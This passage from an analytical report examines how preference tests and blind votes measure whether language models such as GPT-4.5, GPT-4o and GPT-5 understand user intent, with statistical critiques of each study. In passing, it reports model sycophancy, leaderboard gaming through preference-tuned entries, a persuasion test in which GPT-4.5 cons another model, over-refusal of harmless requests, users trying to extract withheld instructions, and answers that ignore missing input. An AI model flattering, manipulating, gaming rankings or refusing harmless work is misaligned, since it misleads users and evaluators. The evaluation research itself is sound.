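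The two answers also differ in length, warmth and format, and only the short one includes a question about what the user would like to do next. A rater who prefers the short answer may be reacting to any of these differences. To check whether raters prefer it because it fits the user's mood, a tester could rewrite the advice in 50 warm words and compare that version with GPT-4.5's answer.

In another of OpenAI's examples, the user is trying to remember an old painting, possibly connected with Rome, in which women burn their boat because they are tired of moving. GPT-4.5 identifies it as *The Trojan Women Setting Fire to Their Fleet* by Claude Lorrain. The other model names the same painter but calls the women "the Women of Cnidus", so it understood the question but got the title wrong. OpenAI reasonably presents this as an example of factual accuracy. But a rater's vote for GPT-4.5's answer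 because it was correct would add as much to its win rate as a vote for the reply about the failed test because it was considerate.

The third example asks for the model's thoughts on space exploration. GPT-4.5 argues in about 80 words that it is essential. The other answer is roughly three times as long, covers some ethical and economic objections, and ends by asking what the user thinks. OpenAI's caption describes GPT-4.5 as "more succinct and conversational". Its answer is more succinct, but the longer one invites further conversation, which OpenAI praised GPT-4.5 for doing in the example about the failed test. A user who wanted a quick opinion would prefer GPT-4.5's answer, but one preparing for a debate might not.

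### Accuracy rose along with preference

SimpleQA is a set of hard, short factual questions with clear answers. GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of them correctly and made up answers to 37.1%, compared with 38.2% and 61.8% for GPT-4o. Each model's two rates add up to about 100%, so neither can have declined to answer very often. GPT-4.5 made up fewer answers because it answered more questions correctly, and there is little sign that it had become more likely to decline when it lacked the answer. The system card reports a similar result for PersonQA, a set of questions about people, where accuracy rose from 28% to 78%.

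This improvement alone could produce a lead as large as the one OpenAI reported. Suppose raters compared the two models only on SimpleQA questions, chose the correct answer whenever only one was correct, and otherwise split evenly. GPT-4.5's win rate would be 50% plus half of its 24.3-point lead in accuracy, or 62.2%. This is close to the 63.2% for professional requests, without any improvement in understanding. Real requests seldom depend on a single obscure fact, and raters often miss errors, so accuracy probably accounts for less than this, though the published figures aren't enough to determine how much less.

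OpenAI also compared GPT-4.5 with o3-mini, a smaller model trained to work through problems in steps before answering. It published these scores, with o3-mini on its "high" setting:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (multilingual knowledge) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
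| MMMU (questions with images) | 74.4% | 69.1% | – |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o, its predecessor, on every test, but it lost to o3-mini by a wide margin on mathematics and SWE-bench Verified and by a smaller one on science. A model that understands that a user wants the right solution to a competition mathematics problem can still get the algebra wrong. OpenAI published no win rate for GPT-4.5 against o3-mini, and a customer choosing between those two models would learn little from the preference comparison with GPT-4o.

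Based on the SWE-Lancer result, Helicone suggested that emotional intelligence may help with real coding jobs, since these involve interpreting what a client wants. That would connect the preference result with performance at work. However, OpenAI's system card reports that deep research, an OpenAI system built around step-by-step reasoning, solved about 46% of the benchmark's code-writing tasks, compared with 20% for GPT-4.5. Reasoning ability therefore seems at least as good an explanation for success on these jobs.

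### Evidence on intent in the system card

Some safety results in the system card bear on intent more directly than the win rates do, although the card contains no preference test. One of the safety tests, XSTest, consists of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Refusing to answer suggests that the model took the words at face value. GPT-4.5 complied with 85% of these requests and GPT-4o with 89%. For requests that used figurative language, the figures were 92% and 100%.

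The scores are consistent with 25 requests of each type, so the overall difference is about ten requests out of 250 and could easily be chance. On OpenAI's standard set of harmless requests, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o tied at 71%. The difference was larger for harmless requests that combined text and images, where GPT-4.5 complied with 31%, compared with 48% for GPT-4o and 96% for o1, an earlier reasoning model. A model can also interpret a request correctly and still refuse it because its training made it cautious. These results don't refute OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.5 understands people better, but they show that any improvement was uneven.

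GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o at obeying a developer's hidden instructions when a user's message conflicted with them. In one test, the hidden instructions told the model to act as a mathematics tutor without revealing the solution, while the user tried to trick it into giving the solution away. GPT-4.5 withheld the solution 77% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o. This improvement in following instructions doesn't show that GPT-4.5 was better at working out what users want, because obeying the developer meant denying the user what they had asked for.

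In a separate test of persuasion, OpenAI had several models play a con artist and try to get GPT-4o to hand over part of an imaginary $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, the highest rate of any model tested, often by asking for only two or three dollars. A model that is good at winning agreement might also be good at making an answer appealing, whether or not the answer is what the user needed. However, the test measured persuasion of a language model rather than people, and nothing suggests that GPT-4.5 manipulated testers in the preference comparison.

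### The InstructGPT study as a standard of disclosure

OpenAI had published far more about an earlier test of the same kind, the comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3 by Ouyang and colleagues.

| | InstructGPT against GPT-3 (2022) | GPT-4.5 against GPT-4o (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 85 ± 3%, or 71 ± 4% when GPT-3 had a well-chosen prefix | 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0%, with no margins of error |
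| Requests | Mainly customers' prompts, at most 200 per user | Creative, professional and everyday; source not given |
| Raters | About 40 screened contractors and a separate held-out group | "Testers" |
| Instructions to raters | Published | Not given |
| Agreement between raters | About 73% and 77% in the two groups | Not given |
| Predecessor | GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters | "GPT-4o", version not given |

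GPT-4o was a far stronger baseline than GPT-3, which had never been trained to follow instructions, so the fall in win rates from 85% to around 60% doesn't mean that progress slowed.

The difference in disclosure is partly due to format, since Ouyang and colleagues were writing a research paper and a product announcement has less room for detail. But OpenAI must have known how many comparisons there were and how it had treated ties, because it needed both to calculate the win rates for GPT-4.5. It could have reported this in two or three sentences in the announcement, or half a page in the system card. Doing so would not have revealed how the model works, so the usual commercial reason for leaving out technical details did not apply.

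### Intent in OpenAI's later launches

OpenAI has since described progress on intent in ways that depend less on which answer people like. *GPT-5 登場* (2025), the Chinese version of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5, describes a system with a quick model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router chooses partly based on evident intent, such as when a user asks the system to think hard. OpenAI trains it on signals including when users switch models, how often they prefer an answer, and measured correctness. The use of a separate measure of correctness suggests that preferences do not reliably reflect it.

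For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* promise "what you asked for with less back and forth". A developer could test this claim about intent without asking users which answer they prefer. It could give them the same tasks with the new model and its predecessor, then count the corrections they make before accepting the result. A low count would not always mean that the model had understood the user, because someone who gives up after one attempt also makes few corrections.

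GPT-5.4 can also set out a plan at the start of its work, so that the user can redirect it before it finishes. A test that compares only finished answers to a single request would not measure this benefit. If the landlord email from earlier in this report were part of a longer job, a model might first plan a friendly message, learn from the tenant that two phone calls had gone unanswered, and then write a firm one. The tenant would get the right email even though the model's first guess about their intent was wrong.

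Longer tasks make head-to-head tests harder to run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes agents that operate computers and carry out complex workflows across several applications. A rater can read two emails in a minute, but checking two completed workflows could take hours. A rater without that time would have to judge the results by how they look.

### Why developers use these tests

The best argument for a preference test of a model like GPT-4.5 is that its improvements were hard to see in any other way. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had access to GPT-4.5 for a few days before its release, found everything a little better, but in ways that were hard to point to. In the notes that Willison quotes, he compares this with a hackathon two years earlier, where participants struggled to find clear examples of GPT-4 outperforming GPT-3.5. A slight improvement spread over many requests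 will show up only in a large enough number of comparisons, not in a handful of examples.

Benchmarks also would not have measured much of what the model was for. OpenAI recommended it for uses including writing, coaching and brainstorming, which have no answer key. It acknowledged that academic benchmarks "don't always reflect real-world usefulness", which is true, though it also suited OpenAI to say so because the new model had scored below its own o3-mini on several of them. Before a launch, the developer may also be the only one able to run a large comparison, because it has the unreleased model and knows what its customers tend to ask.

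OpenAI also published unflattering results, which makes its figures more credible. Its announcement showed that o3-mini was much better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks". If OpenAI had been willing to invent figures, it would probably have chosen one more impressive than 57%.

### The conflict of interest

The developer still has a conflict of interest. It chooses the requests, the raters, the question and the predecessor's settings, and then decides whether to publish. It can do this honestly and still produce a misleading result. Suppose a developer compares two equally good models in ten separate categories, each with a 2.5% chance of a statistically significant win for the new one. There is a 22% chance of at least one such win, and a reader who sees only that category will think the new model is better. There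 is no evidence that OpenAI selected its three categories this way, but no one can rule it out from the announcement.

OpenAI also had more reason than usual to want a good result. According to Kahn, two former employees said the company had intended the model to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the broad improvement this name would have implied. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet earlier the same week, and it scored higher than GPT-4.5 on benchmark results that users posted online. Kahn notes that OpenAI's announcement emphasised "softer, more qualitative metrics". These circumstances gave OpenAI a motive for choosing preference as its measure, but they do not show that the preferences were wrong.

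A comparison that ignores price is also likely to favour a larger and more expensive model. GPT-4.5 cost developers 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input text and 15 times as much for output text. It could also be slow. Willison waited 112 seconds for a simple drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. OpenAI doesn't say whether its testers knew the price or experienced such delays. Price and speed would affect whether a customer chose GPT-4.5, but not whether it understood requests better. OpenAI said that the model was not a replacement for GPT-4o.

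Having someone else repeat a test is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, but outsiders lacked the requests, the instructions to testers and the exact version of GPT-4o, so they could only run a test of their own. They also had limited time to do so through OpenAI's API, because the company decided to phase GPT-4.5 out of it by July 2025, less than five months after launch, as Helicone reports. In an earlier informal poll by Karpathy, GPT-4o had beaten GPT-4.5 in four of five rounds, the opposite of OpenAI's result.

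## Independent blind comparisons of successive models

Karpathy posted his poll on X on the day OpenAI released GPT-4.5. He expected little improvement in mathematics or code, because OpenAI had not trained the new model to reason in steps, but he expected it to be better at tasks that depend on world knowledge, creativity, analogies, general understanding or humour. He picked five "funny/amusing prompts" to test those qualities. He explained the format in his opening post, reprinted in Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price*. For each prompt, one post showed an unlabelled answer from each model, and people voted in the next. He promised to reveal the models after eight hours.

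GPT-4.5 won one round out of five. An Investing.com article, *GPT-4.5* (2025), lists the requests and the new model's share of the vote:

| Request | Votes for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 "roasts" GPT-4, and GPT-4 replies | 56% |
| A stand-up routine criticising OpenAI | 43% |
| A new literary genre that blends cyberpunk, magic and ancient mythology | 35% |
| A nostalgic poem by a retired search engine | 35% |
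| The to-do list of a black hole with impostor syndrome | 36% |

The average is 41%, about 16 points below the win rate that OpenAI reported for creative requests.

### Why the poll does not refute OpenAI's result

Karpathy may not have used the same baseline as OpenAI. Willison says the older model was GPT-4o, and so does *GPT4.5*, a review by a blogger who borrowed the idea for his own test. Karpathy wrote only "GPT4". People often use that name loosely, but he may have meant the original GPT-4 from 2023. If so, GPT-4.5's loss would, if anything, be more surprising than a loss to GPT-4o.

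A bigger problem is that the test used only five requests. If GPT-4.5 really wins on 56.8% of creative requests, it would still win at most one out of five about 11% of the time. Thousands more voters would not help, because they would all judge the same five pairs of answers. A model's answers also vary between attempts, and Karpathy showed only one from each model per request, so a model could lose a round with a weak joke when another attempt would have won.

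The vote shares are harder to dismiss than the number of rounds lost. Treating the five shares as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 52% for GPT-4.5's average share on requests of this kind, which includes an even split but not 56.8%. However, Karpathy did not pick his requests at random. He looked for amusing ones, which are probably not typical of creative requests. He also chose them to bring out qualities in which he expected GPT-4.5 to be better, which should have helped the new model.

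The voters were people who saw the thread on X and chose to vote. They may differ a good deal from OpenAI's testers, but OpenAI doesn't say who its testers were, so there is no way to know which group is more like ordinary users. Some voters may also have tried to guess which answer came from the new model, which many people on X were discussing that day.

Preference votes are a fairly good test of whether a stand-up routine serves its purpose, because voters can tell whether they find it funny. Votes are less useful for an email asking a landlord to repair the heating, because voters can't tell whether it will work. But the poll is poor evidence that either model understood the requests better. Both presumably understood what a nostalgic poem by a retired search engine was meant to be, and the voters were choosing between two attempts at writing one.

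### The appeal to taste

The votes surprised Karpathy. According to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025), a summary of a talk show, he preferred GPT-4.5's answer in all five cases and attributed the disagreement to "high taste". He thought he was noticing things that casual voters missed, such as a punchier roast and more sophisticated rhymes. He had also set the requests, so he knew better than any voter what he wanted. But unlike the voters, he knew which model had written each answer.

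Other people agreed with him. *On GPT-4.5* (Mowshowitz, 2025) collects reactions to the model, including Peter Wildeford's remark that ranking models by writing quality requires people who can recognise good writing, and that many can't. Nabeel Qureshi found the difference between the two poems "stark and obvious", and pointed to studies in which people preferred GPT-4's poetry to that of great human poets. If those studies are right, most voters could easily choose the worse poem.

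If preferring GPT-4.5 is the sign of good taste, no poll could count against the model. When it lost four of the five rounds, its admirers concluded that the voters had poor taste, but they would have taken five wins as confirmation of their view.

Mowshowitz's own choices don't fit the explanation very well. He writes about AI for a living and believes GPT-4.5 has some real advantages, yet he sided with the public in four of the five rounds. In the three where that meant choosing the older model, he thought both answers were bad and picked the slightly less awful one. He also asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to guess which model wrote each answer and which answer was better, and its guesses looked random. A commenter on his post thought the most obvious thing about the pairs was their similarity. When answers are that close, many votes may not reflect a settled preference.

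A fair test of the taste explanation would have to define taste beforehand. Testers could recruit published poets and comedy writers, show them unlabelled answers to a few hundred requests, and check whether these writers agree with one another more than members of the public do and whether they prefer GPT-4.5. If the difference is as stark as Qureshi found it, the writers should do both.

Even a clear result in GPT-4.5's favour would not settle whether it understands user intent better. Most people who ask for a funny poem want one that they and their friends will enjoy. If they enjoy the simpler rhymes more, the model that wrote those rhymes gave them what they wanted, whatever a poet thinks of it. Expert judgement is a better guide when users rely on the model to know more than they do, as with a contract or a medical question.

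Taste matters less when a request has a correct answer. Box, a company that stores business documents, tested GPT-4.5 before its release by having it extract 17,000 pieces of information from more than 500 legal contracts. Kowatek quotes Box's chief executive, Aaron Levie, as saying that GPT-4.5's accuracy was 19 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. Levie had a reason to be enthusiastic, since he was announcing that Box would offer the model to its customers, but the gap is large. It also fits OpenAI's own results, where GPT-4.5's biggest lead was on professional requests. A model can be much better than its predecessor at reading contracts without having improved at stand-up comedy.

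*GPT-4.5*, the Investing.com article, also describes a small set of trials by Raj Dandeker of Vizuara Labs that bear more directly on intent. When he asked GPT-4.5 and the older model to teach a basic machine-learning algorithm, they gave nearly identical answers, and he saw no sign of the better understanding that OpenAI had claimed. Neither model asked for context in response to most of his questions about emotional situations, but GPT-4.5 did once, when he wanted help with an email about a conflict. A question like that would have helped the tenant who had already phoned the landlord twice. A single instance is only anecdotal evidence, though, and Dandeker was not impressed enough to think the model was worth its price.

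### Surge AI's comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5

After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 and some users protested, Surge AI compared the two models in a blind test. It paid 490 vetted evaluators, who spent 750 hours on 850 conversations, or about 53 minutes each. The evaluators wrote their own prompts on topics where personality matters, such as sensitive life advice, venting or casual conversation. Surge AI left out science and advanced reasoning. The evaluators then saw one answer from each model, labelled A and B in a random order for each conversation.

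Before choosing, the raters scored each answer on 13 points and explained their scores in writing. For most points, they judged whether the answer had no issues, minor issues or major issues in an area such as length, emotional intelligence, sycophancy, truthfulness or instruction following. These first-person raters had plenty of time and gave written reasons. OpenAI's published account of its GPT-4.5 test does not establish any of this about its raters.

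The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of comparisons and GPT-5 in 43%, and 9% were ties. Surge AI describes this in one place as a slight preference for GPT-4o and in another as "a clear preference". The first description is closer. GPT-4o won 48/91, or 52.7%, of the decided comparisons, of which there were about 774. The standard error is

√(0.527 × 0.473 / 774) ≈ 0.018,

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 56%, and that includes an even split. If evaluators had no preference overall, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 13% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 52.7%, Surge AI would have needed about 2,600 decided comparisons.

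This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, which is close to true here. The average evaluator contributed fewer than two conversations, so a small group of people with unusual tastes could not have decided the result.

It is less clear what counted as a tie. Surge AI describes a seven-point scale with "About the same" in the middle, but its list of questions has eight options, and the middle two combine being unsure with finding one answer "negligibly better". If the evaluators saw the eight-point version, the 9% counted as ties presumably combines those two options and so includes some slight preferences.

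Surge AI paid for the study itself and did not work with any AI developer on it. But it sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, and its conclusion that models need more work on personality and personalisation suits that business. Surge AI therefore has a reason to find that human judgement reveals something important, and perhaps to call a five-point gap clear, but this interest doesn't favour either of the two models.

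### Opposite wishes behind similar requests

The written reasons are more informative than the percentages. One evaluator, frustrated by a lack of success at dating, wrote that GPT-4o had treated the topic as highly sensitive and in need of "a lot of emotional padding". The evaluator wanted practical advice and preferred GPT-5 because it offered suggestions, such as working on self-awareness and asking trusted friends for feedback. Another frustrated evaluator wanted to vent and thought GPT-4o tried too hard to fix the problem, but found GPT-5 worse because its bulleted list of solutions did not suit such a sensitive conversation.

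Both people were describing a model's failure to understand what they wanted, and both were in a position to know. But GPT-5's habit of offering solutions won it one vote and lost it the other. The votes therefore don't show that GPT-5 understood the first person better than it understood the second, since it may have been inclined to give advice to both.

A near-even split between two models can reveal very little about how well either understands users. As a simplified example, suppose half of all users who describe a personal problem want advice and half want sympathy. One model always gives advice and the other always gives sympathy. Each will win half of the comparisons, although neither tries to work out what the user wants. Now suppose a third model tries to tell the two kinds of user apart and is right 80% of the time. If raters split evenly when both answers are of the same kind,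 it will beat either of the others in 65% of comparisons. A developer whose new model has become better at reading people should be able to show a lead of about that size on requests of this kind.

A user can want more than one thing from a reply. One evaluator wrote that GPT-5 met a "need for logic" but not a "desire for connection", and found that GPT-4o had picked up on the vulnerability in the prompt. Users also sometimes want something that won't help them. Surge AI called GPT-4o's reassurance on dating "terrible advice", because someone who goes on many dates without success may need to change something, and noted that venting can make a person angrier. Both points concern what is good for the user in the long run, which a rater who has just read a comforting answer is not well placed to judge.

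A model can have a real fault without losing the overall preference vote. Evaluators reported at least minor sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's, or about 77 answers against 17. This difference favours GPT-5 and is very unlikely to be chance, whereas the difference in overall preference favoured GPT-4o and could be chance. Sycophancy may also be more common than these figures suggest, since people don't always recognise flattery when they are the ones being flattered. When GPT-4o told an evaluator who felt anxious at the gym that merely thinking about a plan was brave, the evaluator found the compliment unnecessary, but someone else might have been pleased by it.

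GPT-5 also did better at keeping a conversation going. GPT-4o often ended without a question, which some evaluators found dismissive. GPT-5 usually offered a next step, such as drafting a note to a friend. Evaluators who considered only this part of the answer thought it made GPT-5 seem "a better listener", but they also found its offers formulaic. Because evaluators compared one response from each model side by side, their votes would mainly reflect how the offer sounded, not whether the next step was useful.

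Evaluators thought both models sounded robotic in more than half of their answers, though GPT-4o did so less often. Votes for GPT-4o therefore often went to the better of two unsatisfactory answers.

### A public blind-voting site for GPT-5

In the same weeks, an anonymous developer built a website that let anyone compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. VentureBeat reports that visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, voted in each for one of two unlabelled answers to the same prompt, and then learned which model they had favoured. Social media posts suggest that a slight majority preferred GPT-5, while a substantial share preferred GPT-4o.

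These results are weak evidence. VentureBeat gives no overall tally, and people are more likely to post a result that surprises them or supports their side of an argument. Five rounds also reveal little about one person's preference. Someone with no preference would still pick the same model in at least four of the five rounds 37.5% of the time. Over 20 rounds, that person would split 15 to 5 or wider only about 4% of the time, so the longer version was worth the extra few minutes.

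The site's developer told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". Surge AI mentions no such instruction in its description of its method. Its evaluators remarked on GPT-4o's emojis and on bulleted lists, and some of them had probably used GPT-4o for months. They may have recognised it even with the labels hidden, at a time when many users had strong opinions about its removal.

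But stripping out the formatting also removes some of what people were judging. Surge AI's evaluators complained that bulleted lists felt wrong in an intimate conversation, and they liked GPT-4o partly for its casual style. On the website, neither model could gain or lose much from these features. This might partly explain why GPT-5 seemed to do slightly better there than in Surge AI's test. However, the website's prompts also covered technical problems, and neither result is precise enough to establish that the two differ. Testers have to decide whether formatting disguises the answer and should be removed, or is part of the answer. When the test is meant to measure how well a model understands user intent, formatting is often part of the answer, since a person who wants to talk to a friend presumably doesn't want a list.

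Both tests used a chat version of GPT-5, which the website's developer said answered without reasoning first. Some of the largest improvements that OpenAI claimed for GPT-5 depended on reasoning. For example, VentureBeat reports that factual errors fell by 80% in reasoning mode. The two tests therefore compared the models' conversational style more than their abilities. On sycophancy, though, OpenAI's figures and Surge AI's are consistent. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI had cut sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6%.

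### LMArena

The tests described so far each covered one pair of models for a few days or weeks. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects votes continuously. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one or declares a draw before learning which models they were. LMArena combines the votes into a score for each model.

The visitors write their own requests, so they know what they wanted, and no developer picks the questions. Those are two advantages over OpenAI's test of GPT-4.5, as OpenAI described it. However, Willison (2025) describes the visitors as a large community of model enthusiasts, and they are not a cross-section of users. An enthusiast may type a riddle to find out which model is cleverer, while a tenant with broken heating wants an email. The enthusiast can also vote without using the answer for anything.

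Developers have a reason to tune their models to a popular leaderboard. In March 2025, Mowshowitz called the Arena "mostly useless now" in *On GPT-4.5*, though he was surprised by how long it had stayed useful before developers learned to game it. The following month, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena said it was changing its policies to prevent such confusion.

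In an interview that Willison quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of the model that could rank near the top, and that the version Meta released had no such tuning and ranked lower. He had an obvious interest in playing down a mediocre ranking. But if his account is right, a developer could gain many places by adjusting a model to voters' tastes, without years of research.

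The tuned version may still have understood users better. Training on human preferences made InstructGPT better at following instructions, and Meta's experimental model could have gained some of the same benefit. But Meta released the other version, which suggests that it did not consider the votes a sufficient guide to what its users needed. Zuckerberg said the company would instead be guided mainly by its own products.

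*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) uses Chatbot Arena as an example of how benchmarks become more susceptible to distortion as more people rely on them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which develops language models and so competes with the companies at the top of the leaderboard. That is a reason to read their criticism carefully, though it doesn't change whether the problem exists.

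Selection can distort a ranking even if nobody tunes a model for the votes. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a new model, tests each against the same opponent with 1,000 votes, and publishes only the best score. Each score has a standard error of about 11 Elo points, so the best of the ten will exceed the true value by about 17 points on average, purely by chance. That would make an even match look like a win rate of 52.4%. That apparent lead is nearly as large as GPT-4o's lead over GPT-5 in Surge AI's test. Retesting the chosen version with fresh votes would remove the bias.

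Tuning is harder to deal with, because a tuned model will win fresh votes as well. LMArena can require developers to enter only the version they release, which would have ruled out an entry like Meta's. But a developer willing to ship the tuned version can follow that rule and still rank higher.

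## Tests in which the user's intent is known

LMArena's visitors leave no record of what they wanted, so nobody can check their votes against their intent. A direct test of intent needs such a record, from a source other than the answers or people's reactions to them.

Suppose 100 people each paste in a cover letter and write, "Can you improve this?" Sixty of them want proofreading and 40 want a rewrite, and each says which in a note that the models and raters never see. Model A always proofreads, and model B always rewrites. Outside raters who assume that "improve" means "rewrite" will prefer B every time, even though the notes show that A did what 60 of the 100 people wanted.

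More perceptive outside raters would not solve the problem. If they realised that most people want proofreading and judged every letter as a proofreading request, A would win every comparison, including the 40 in which it failed the user. If they guessed "proofreading" for a random 60% of the letters and "rewrite" for the rest, A's win rate would be correct, at 60%, but 48% of the individual verdicts would be wrong.

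First-person raters would prefer A 60% of the time, and each verdict would be correct. But A's lead wouldn't show that it understands users better, because A and B each give every user the same kind of answer, whether advice or sympathy. With the notes, a tester can check whether a model's answers change with what users want. The requests here give the models little evidence of what each person wants, since all 100 people typed the same words. A test of understanding has to include some clue, such as a remark that the application is due in an hour, or let the models ask.

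Users should write the notes before they see any answers, because people partly form their preferences while they compare. Someone who wanted proofreading may see an impressive rewrite and decide the letter needed one. They may be right, but their vote would no longer show which model had understood the request.

### Users and outside raters on the same conversations

The InstructGPT study used only outside raters' judgements. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) also collected judgements from the users themselves. In this study, 39 crowd workers held 314 conversations of about ten turns each with GPT-4o or a Llama model from Meta. Workers described an emotional experience in half of the conversations and explored a factual topic in the other half. The researchers instructed the model to match the worker's style or to avoid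 matching it, or gave it no instruction about style.

After each conversation, the worker rated it from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how much they liked it and how similar the model's style was to their own. For 96 of the conversations, three outside raters then answered the same questions as if they were the user. The results are correlations, which are 1 when two sets of ratings put the conversations in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

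| Ratings compared | Emotional conversations | Factual conversations |
|---|---|---|
| User's view of style similarity and user's preference | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Outside raters' preference and user's preference | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Outside raters' view of style similarity and user's preference | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| Outside raters' and user's views of style similarity | −0.28 | 0.01 |

Users liked the conversations in which they thought the model wrote as they did, and outside raters could not tell which those were. For preference tests the second row matters most. Outside raters who tried to put themselves in the user's place hardly predicted what the user liked in emotional conversations, and did so only moderately in factual ones. Of the six correlations that involve outside raters, only the 0.35 is statistically significant. (The paper's text gives 0.28 for the factual conversations in the third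 row, but this seems to be a slip, because its full set of results has 0.28 for a different pair of ratings.)

Some of the gap is noise. With only 50 emotional conversations, the 95% interval around 0.14 runs from about −0.14 to 0.40. The outside raters also disagreed a good deal, with chance-corrected agreement below 0.25 for every quality. If agreement was just under 0.25 for preference, correcting for the unreliable ratings would raise the two correlations to roughly 0.20 and 0.49. But a developer who relies on outside raters also faces this noise, and more of it with only one rater per comparison.

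The 0.75 is not good evidence that matching a user's style makes the user like a model. The same person gave both ratings within minutes, and someone who enjoyed a conversation may rate the model higher on everything. Users' preferences were about as closely related to how empathetic (0.74) and how engaging (0.80) they found the model.

One example in Numaya and colleagues' paper bears on intent more than on style. A user wrote that they had been ready to do their taxes at the weekend, with all their documents in order. The model guessed that something unexpected had come up. The user said no, it had been a couple of days before the deadline. The model then guessed that they were cutting it close, and the user corrected it again. Outside raters gave the conversation an average of 4.33 for similarity of style, but the user gave it 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user noticed an early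 mismatch between their own formal tone and the model's casual one. It seems at least as likely that the user was annoyed at being misread twice and gave a low rating for that reason, even though the form asked about style.

But the study recorded what users liked afterwards, not what they had wanted beforehand. Casual conversation also gives a model no task to get wrong. Outside raters might do better with a cover letter or a contract, where the text gives them more to judge by.

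### Answers written for different goals

A tester can also know the intent by assigning it. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) used short scenarios in which one character gives another feedback on something, such as a piano performance. Each scenario stated the speaker's true opinion, on a scale from zero to three hearts, and usually a goal of being informative, kind, or both. In the study, 156 people and three language models wrote what the speaker should say, and 156 evaluators then compared pairs of these responses.

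In one comparison, evaluators chose between a response written by a person and one written by a model, and they preferred the model's in 66% of trials. As in other head-to-head tests, they may simply have liked the model's prose. In another comparison, models wrote both responses, but only one was written for the goal in the scenario. The evaluators chose that response 75.0% of the time, compared with 65.9% when people wrote both.

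A general liking for models' prose cannot explain why evaluators chose the matching response in 75% of the models' pairs, because models wrote both responses in each pair. If evaluators chose the matching response whenever they could tell the difference and guessed otherwise, they could tell the difference in half of the models' pairs and about a third of the pairs written by people. A developer could use the same design to compare a new model with its predecessor. Each model would answer the same requests under two different goals, and evaluators who knew the goal would choose between that model's two answers. If they picked the matching answer 75% of the time for the new model and 65% for the old one, the new model would be better at adapting to what someone wants, regardless of which model's writing people prefer.

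A high rate could also come from exaggeration. If a model gushes when told to be kind and is blunt when told to be informative, evaluators can easily spot the answer that matches the goal, but a tactful person might not give either answer. In an earlier part of the study, where people and models chose from eight fixed phrases, models tended to settle on one phrase while people spread their choices over several. Models also sometimes softened a criticism even when the only goal was to be informative, where people would more often say that the performance "was bad". The overall preference did not reveal this fault. Yet when everyone wrote freely, evaluators preferred the models' responses by the widest margin for the informative goal, choosing them 72% of the time.

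Some scenarios gave no goal, so they show which goal a model defaults to. These defaults are habits, like model A's proofreading. Without a goal, GPT-4o's choices of phrase correlated at 0.99 with its choices when told to be informative, but at only 0.31 with its choices when told to be kind. The choices of the newest Llama model in the study were closest to those it made when told to be both.

The design's main weakness is that the researchers told the models the goal, which users often don't do. A model that perfectly follows an instruction to be kind may still miss the signs that a nervous pianist wants kindness. To test whether a model notices such signs, a tester would have to include only clues to the goal in the request, or describe the task only to the user, as some studies of programmers do. The goals were also artificial, because the evaluators read them in a vignette about invented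 characters and no real person had to hear the feedback.

### Omitted and misread parts of a request

Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, take the record of intent from the request itself. They use the term "intent hallucination" for an answer that omits part of a request or responds to something that isn't in it. To detect this, a language model splits the request into separate constraints, sorts them into three levels of importance, and decides whether the answer satisfies each one. The score is

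score = 10 × (total weight of the satisfied constraints) / (total weight of all constraints).

Subject, action, place and time belong to the top level, qualifiers and quantities to the middle level, and anything else, such as an exclusion, to the lowest. Suppose the three levels have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a user asks a model to proofread a cover letter, keep it to 300 words and leave the opening alone. The letter and the proofreading count 3 each, the length 2 and the opening 1, for a total of 9. A model that returns a well-written 300-word rewrite with a new opening meets only the letter and length requirements, so it earns 5 of the 9 points and scores 5.6 out of 10. Hao and colleagues treat scores of 7 or lower as signs of a major failure, but an outside rater might love the rewrite.

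The researchers applied the method to samples from FaithQA, their collection of 20,068 requests. GPT-4o satisfied every constraint in 49% of its answers to factual questions, 38% of its stories and 40% of its poems. It did much worse when the researchers removed something the task required, such as one of three articles it was supposed to compare. It should have pointed out the gap or asked for the missing text, but it answered perfectly in only 6% to 12% of these cases. When it failed, it often carried on as if nothing were missing.

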